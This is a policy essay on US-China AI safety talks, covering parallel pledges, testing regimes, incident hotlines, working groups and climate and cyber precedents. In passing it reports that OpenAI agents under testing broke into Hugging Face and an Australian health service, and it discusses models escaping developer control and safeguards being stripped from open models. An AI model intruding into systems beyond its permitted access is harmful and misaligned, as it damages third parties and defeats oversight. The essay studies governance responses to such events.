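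Breaking an AI agreement doesn't always bring a large advantage. A government that fails to report an accident doesn't get a more powerful model by doing so, and one that keeps a human in charge of its nuclear weapons loses little if its rival does not. Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel while still disputing chips and trade. The climate record is relevant to agreements like these, in which each side mostly promises what it would want to do anyway.

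Better verification could make more ambitious agreements possible. If inspectors could detect forbidden training within days, and the chips could be stopped before the training finished, the payoff from cheating would be much less than 8. Governments that would be foolish to attempt a limited pause today might then be able to maintain one.

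## Parallel pledges and working groups applied to AI

Inspectors cannot yet detect forbidden training within days, so in most feasible agreements, each government would promise something it has its own reasons to do. Several specialists published plans for the AI dialogue in 2026, and they disagree mainly about whether officials should bargain at all.

### Exchange or bargain?

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would test and regulate its own models for its own security, whatever the other did. Officials would meet to warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing for dangerous abilities. Sheehan doesn't think the two countries need the same rules yet. Even the leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful,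 so he thinks it matters more that both countries get better at this than that they use the same approach.

The difficulty is choosing which methods to share. Sheehan suggests that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the example still gives officials a reason to share methods that improve safety much more than capability and hold back others.

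Sheehan also expects talks to ease the pressure to race. Leaders in each country will tend to assume the worst if they know nothing about the other's testing. He argues that a long technical discussion often makes it clear whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, without either side having to take the other's word for it. That seems right, although specialists can understand a danger and still have no influence over when a company releases a model.

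In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) apply the idea more strictly. Neither side would adopt a safeguard only because the other had agreed to. Technical officials would meet often to discuss a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Export controls, limits on open models, and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

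MacCarthy and Schonander's precedent is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted humans to control the decision to use them, so the two negotiated only when and how to say so. The 2014 climate announcement was similar but involved more bargaining. The Americans persuaded China to publish its 20% goal, and either president could have refused to appear with the other if the other's target was weak. MacCarthy and Schonander's version gives up that leverage, which would be worth keeping because a government can use it to press its rival to publish an internal rule without offering chips in return.

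McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, wants a more ambitious eventual agreement but expects less from the current talks. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he proposes an agreement that would limit China's AI development while accepting modest limits on America's. Before the Beijing summit in May, he estimated that China was only about eight months behind, and he thinks it will refuse limits while it hopes to catch up. He would therefore tighten export controls until the American lead reached 18 to 24 months. He thinks Beijing would then fear American models enough to want limits on them, and would expect Washington to detect any cheating.

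The Cold War gives McGuire's theory mixed support. He points out that Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which fits his argument. But a big lead evidently does not guarantee an agreement, since Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The two sides first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

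It is also uncertain whether export controls can produce such a lead. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May. However, benchmarks are a crude measure, and McGuire's policy has not yet been tested because Washington did not restrict rented chips until November.

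In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress was more hopeful about what officials could discuss immediately. It wanted them to talk openly about slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and it proposed five results for the September meetings.

| Proposed result | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A line for urgent warnings | Agreed in September, with few details |
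| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development | None published |
| A regular working group, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue exists, but neither government has reported the exchange due in November |
| A declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None published |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Separate texts about "risks and benefits" |

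The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a commentary by China's state broadcaster, which wanted the talks to separate real dangers from commercial competition. Adopting a Chinese phrase was a sensible way to engage Beijing, though agreeing on what it covers would be much harder.

The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain from publishing its methods for controlling AI even if China published nothing, because a Chinese model that stays under control is safer for Americans too. But some safety research also makes models more capable, so Washington would probably not agree to publish all of it.

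### Choosing the subjects

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 40 policy and company documents in their original languages to find subjects on which the two countries already agree. It sorts the contents using categories adapted from an existing archive of AI rules, then compares the risks that each country's documents describe and the remedies they favour. It finds moderate or strong overlap on transparent algorithms, reliable systems, the use of AI to improve safety, and the need to involve many kinds of organisations in governance.

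Comparing documents is a useful way to find an opening subject, but documents are often most similar where they are vague. Almost any government will say it wants reliable AI, though it may still refuse to discuss how reliable its own systems are.

In 2026, Kimmel instead surveyed thirteen people with experience of such talks, drawing partly on the topics that Siddiqui and colleagues had identified. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues. They rated each of twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make real progress) and for value in reducing serious risks.

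Both groups thought that cooperation on these subjects would be valuable, but they differed on how feasible it was. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached some agreement, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software, which companies in both countries use. The unofficial participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the subjects more urgent.

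When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that current or coming models could help someone build chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
- controls on models to prevent biological misuse
- dangers from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Thirteen people are too few to support a precise ranking. If one former official had changed a rating by two points, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel, a former diplomat, recruited mainly from his own professional contacts. The former officials all came from the American side, so the results cannot show what Beijing would find feasible. The gap between the groups may exist because the officials know better how such talks fail, or because bad experiences have made them too pessimistic about a new subject.

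Still, a Chinese specialist reached a similar conclusion about where to begin. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, sees misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Her view isn't official policy, but it suggests that the ranking isn't only an American preference.

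### What the two governments already require

The 2014 climate targets grew out of policies that each government was already planning. An AI announcement would also have to start from domestic rules, and the American rules are new and partly secret.

Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) explains that security agencies use a classified measure of a model's cyber abilities to decide which models qualify. They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models.

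The government has gone further than the order. On 12 June it used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's new Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from everyone until the government relented. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls this, in effect, a secret licensing system. In September the administration had still not published its framework for the voluntary scheme, which exempted open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

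China requires developers to register their models and test them under technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. Sheehan considers the Chinese regulations the most extensive in the world and thinks they did not dramatically slow innovation. Regulators have since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots, and are now working on rules for AI agents. But they originally built the system mainly to control information online, so a model that passes a Chinese test may still be able to help with a weapon.

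Disclosure by Chinese companies is also patchy. A September opinion column in Jewish World Review reported that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release over the past year.

### An illustrative joint announcement

The following draft, which neither government has proposed, shows what parallel pledges on AI could look like. Like the 2014 announcement, it would describe intentions, and neither country's pledges would depend legally on the other's.

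| Subject | The United States intends to | China intends to | What the other side could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Offer a government test of up to 30 days for every model covered by the June order, and make best efforts to include all major developers | Add tests for cyberattacks and loss of control to its registration system | Published rules and yearly totals; China's open models in detail, closed American models only from outside |
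| Incident warnings | Send written notice within 24 hours of learning that an American model has broken into a system in China | Send the same notice about a Chinese model in the United States | Notices it receives, and break-ins it discovers in its own networks |
| Weapons misuse | Extend government tests to biological, chemical and nuclear risks | Require similar tests before registration | Whether released models refuse an agreed set of harmless test questions |

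For testing, each government would publish once a year how many models it had examined and for which risks. This seemingly small promise would require the United States to change course, because administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. China would make public a system that foreigners often misunderstand, much as it published its internal energy goal in 2014.

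The American government would learn more than the Chinese government. Chinese companies let anyone download most of their models, so American testers can examine them in detail without asking Beijing. The leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers can see only their responses, if they can get access at all. Beijing could reasonably ask Washington to pledge more in return, such as a short public report on each model tested.

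The Chinese state television commentary also demanded that Washington subject its own companies to outside audits. As the Center for American Progress notes, Illinois has already passed a law requiring independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. American negotiators could point to that law but could not promise that Illinois would keep it.

The incident pledge avoids part of the problem of deciding what counts as "serious". If a model breaks into a system in the other country, the model's home government sends a notice, however small the damage. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian health service would not require a warning to Beijing, but a similar intrusion into a Chinese hospital would. The pledge would need a second trigger to cover a model that was running beyond its developer's control but had not yet reached the other country.

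The 24-hour limit would begin only when the government learned of the incident, so a company that was slow to report could make it meaningless. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, but that is far too slow for a warning meant to prevent retaliation, and the reports go to the state, not the federal government. The federal government would need a faster national rule or firm agreements with the companies. China's AI regulations already require some incident reporting, but its officials would also have to pass the reports to the people staffing the channel.

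The United States has more experience with AI weapons risks than the June order implies. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models in secret for nuclear and radiological risks. It also helped Anthropic build filters to detect dangerous requests, and the two are sharing the method with other American developers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as dangers. Asia Society thinks these risks may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants weapons knowledge to reach third parties.

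The governments would promise to run the tests without sharing them, to avoid spreading dangerous skills. Each could then ask the other's released models a set of harmless questions that a safeguarded model should refuse. This would show whether a company had installed safeguards, but not whether they would stop a determined expert. Users can also strip the safeguards from an open model, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as an unsolved technical problem. Since nobody can recall an open model, testing would have to come before its release.

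The American promises would be easy to reverse. A new president could cancel the June order in a day, as Trump cancelled Obama's and Biden's climate policies. If Congress put the testing scheme into law, as it did with HFC cuts, China would have more reason to expect it to last.

### How companies kept their Seoul promises

AI companies have already made parallel pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would explain what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later.

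METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, a respectable result for a voluntary promise. The list included most of the leading American developers but none of the Chinese signatories. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline, and the signatories had not agreed on who would judge whether a published framework was any good.

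It also proved harder to check whether a company was following its framework than whether it had published one. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not publish a detailed safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was keeping them. Critics could tell that the report was late because the release date was public, but they had no such way to tell whether Google's internal tests had influenced the decision to release the model.

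The governments could reduce such arguments by specifying what each pledge will produce and when. A pledge to publish the number of models tested by 31 January leaves much less room for dispute than a promise to take testing seriously.

### A working group for AI

An announcement needs officials to carry it out. Asia Society warns that a leaders' endorsement without suitable agencies behind it gives the two governments "a channel, not a process". It argues that in both countries, authority and knowledge of how to test models are often held by different people. No American agency is clearly responsible for deciding when the government should examine a model, and China has no evaluator with clear authority.

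Choosing chairs for an AI working group is difficult. In the climate talks, Stern and Xie had the rank to reach their leaders and the time to learn each other's limits. Bessent and He Lifeng have the rank, but they also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, and Bessent has only a small staff. They could remain in overall charge and each name a deputy to work on AI full time. The deputies should come from agencies involved in testing or regulation, and they should have alternates so that the group does not depend on one friendship.

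Delegations also need to match in expertise. They did not match in Geneva in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment says the two sides had expected different conversations. Asia Society describes even the American team as generalists from the White House and State Department. The governments should exchange names before each meeting and postpone any technical item for which one side has no specialist. MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour in July that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the most senior leaders of the Communist Party. Someone that senior could get decisions made, but he would need testers and cyber specialists with him.

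The group should begin with the three subjects in the announcement. There were five climate projects in 2013, but the officials working on them were not also trying to build an emergency channel. Delegates will inevitably raise other disputes. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) accepts that China will bring up export controls and that the Americans will bring up AI's use in human rights abuses. Since the working group cannot resolve either dispute, the paper recommends moving quickly to subjects on which the two sides' interests coincide.

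A good first item would be the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center for American Progress wants American officials to brief China on the attack and answer questions. Xiao adds that an open model from Z.ai helped contain it, so Chinese experts might be able to contribute. Much of the story is already public, so officials would discuss what is known before negotiating over what they must disclose. This fits the "selective sharing" that Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended at an October event covered by China Daily.

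The founding text should set the dates of the first two meetings. The climate group of 2013 had a yearly deadline and launched its projects within three months, whereas the Glasgow group had no fixed date and took two and a half years to hold a full meeting. The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi agreed on in May 2026 falls between the two. It first met on 13 November, by video, according to Ng. An AI group would need to meet at least four times a year, because companies replace their best models so quickly. It could alternate between meeting by video and meeting in a third country, as Xiao suggests for scientists who worry that taking part could hinder later travel or academic exchanges.

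Companies and universities have most of the knowledge the group needs. Kimmel proposes that Washington invite public comments on the AI talks, as it did for the Board of Trade. Companies could then tell officials which risks they cannot handle without the other government. They would also lobby for their own interests, so officials should make the decisions themselves.

The deputies should report to Trump and Xi before each summit. Upcoming summits drove most of the progress in the climate talks, and Chan considers approval from the top especially important on the Chinese side. But summits can also crowd out detailed work. A short written report would let the presidents approve small steps without turning each one into a public contest.

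Finally, the group needs a rule for crises. China's suspension of climate talks in 2022 lasted until the presidents met, partly because nobody below them had the authority to restart work. The founding text could let either side suspend meetings for 90 days, after which they would resume unless that side announced a new suspension. Either government could still keep renewing its suspension, but ending one would no longer require a summit. The incident channel should be set up in a separate document that stays in force during any suspension.

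### Would the talks only buy time?

Kimmel describes sceptics who think China gains from long talks because they delay American action. He adds that either government might want to talk without acting, for instance to look responsible or to add some good news to a difficult summit. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) doubts that guardrails without verification or enforcement will restrain China. He wants to judge summits by whether Beijing carries out its earlier promises, and points to slow purchases of American soybeans after the May summit.

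So far the AI talks have not stopped Washington from acting, since it tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Parallel pledges would not require either country to wait for the other. The greater risk of delay is domestic, because an official could oppose a new testing law on the grounds that talks with China were under way. The best protection is to keep making domestic rules in the meantime and to give each pledge a deadline, so that everyone would know if two yearly totals failed to appear.

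The two sides can also seem to agree because they use the same words for different things. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for AI to be "secure and controllable", he may partly mean that China should control its own technology and be safe from foreign threats, whereas an American might think only of protecting users. A glossary helps, but officials can avoid much of the problem by describing events. They can more easily agree on whether a model entered a hospital's network without permission than on whether it was controllable.

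### The cyber agreement of 2015

Obama and Xi made a pledge about hacking during the September 2015 state visit that produced their second climate statement. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also created a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for cybercrime cases.

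At first the promise seemed to work. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had dropped sharply. But the drop had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, around the time American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. By late 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

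Much of the wording of the September 2015 climate promise entered the Paris Agreement, while the cyber promise made that month failed within a few years. It failed partly because a government can gain a great deal by stealing trade secrets and suffers almost none of the harm. Another reason is that the agreement banned theft based on its purpose. It still permitted spying on a company for military reasons, so an American who discovered a break-in also had to prove why the Chinese government wanted the files.

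AI pledges should therefore not depend on intent. Each side would give notice whenever one of its models broke into a computer system, whether by accident or on purpose. This would not stop a government from using AI to steal secrets, and no government would report its own spying. The pledge would be useful for accidents, when both sides want the truth communicated. But if one side repeatedly found break-ins that the other had not reported, it would stop believing the warnings it did receive.

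### A hotline that nobody answers

The obvious objection to an incident channel is the failed call during the 2023 balloon incident, when the Pentagon used the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two militaries had set up for crises. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. It had apparently treated answering as a favour to an unfriendly government, much as Beijing treated the climate talks in 2022. Kimmel recalls that China also pulled back from contact after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

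A written message can be received without a senior person, who may want instructions before accepting a telephone call. The Moscow hotline of 1963 was a teleprinter, and in the late 1980s Washington and Moscow opened centres that exchanged routine written notices about missile tests around the clock. An AI channel could work the same way, with duty officers on both sides who would not need permission to read a warning. Daily test messages would quickly show if either government had disconnected the line.

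This still would not make the recipient believe it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Xiao would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and develop a fuller system later. If those contacts had already exchanged a dozen notices about minor incidents, they would have some basis for judging a serious one.

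### Chips for safety

Some of the disagreement about export controls is tactical. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* sets out the main positions. Anthropic wants tighter controls, arguing that if China caught up, companies and governments in both countries would feel more pressure to neglect safety. The analyst Paul Triolo replies that trying to hold China back will make technical cooperation harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider easing controls in exchange for a safety agreement, since the controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI.

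Sheehan opposes such an exchange because he thinks that real progress on safety takes sustained effort and that a government making a half-hearted concession will not sustain it. Timing is also a problem, because Washington cannot easily recover American chips once they reach a Chinese data centre, while Beijing could relax its tests a year later. The United States could approve chips in small batches and stop if China broke its promise, but it would first need a reliable way to detect a breach.

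Mallaby's proposal would make more sense for a large agreement that China would otherwise refuse, such as a verified limit on training. Applied to the three pledges in the draft, it would reward China with chips for protecting itself from terrorists and runaway software. It would also give China a reason to withhold ordinary safety work whenever it wanted more chips.

Chinese officials will still have chips in mind even if the subject is off the agenda. Xiao asks only that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. Washington did the opposite in November. If US officials believe a restriction is necessary, they can usually announce it a few weeks earlier or later with little disadvantage, and their Chinese counterparts would find it easier to come to the meeting prepared to discuss other subjects.
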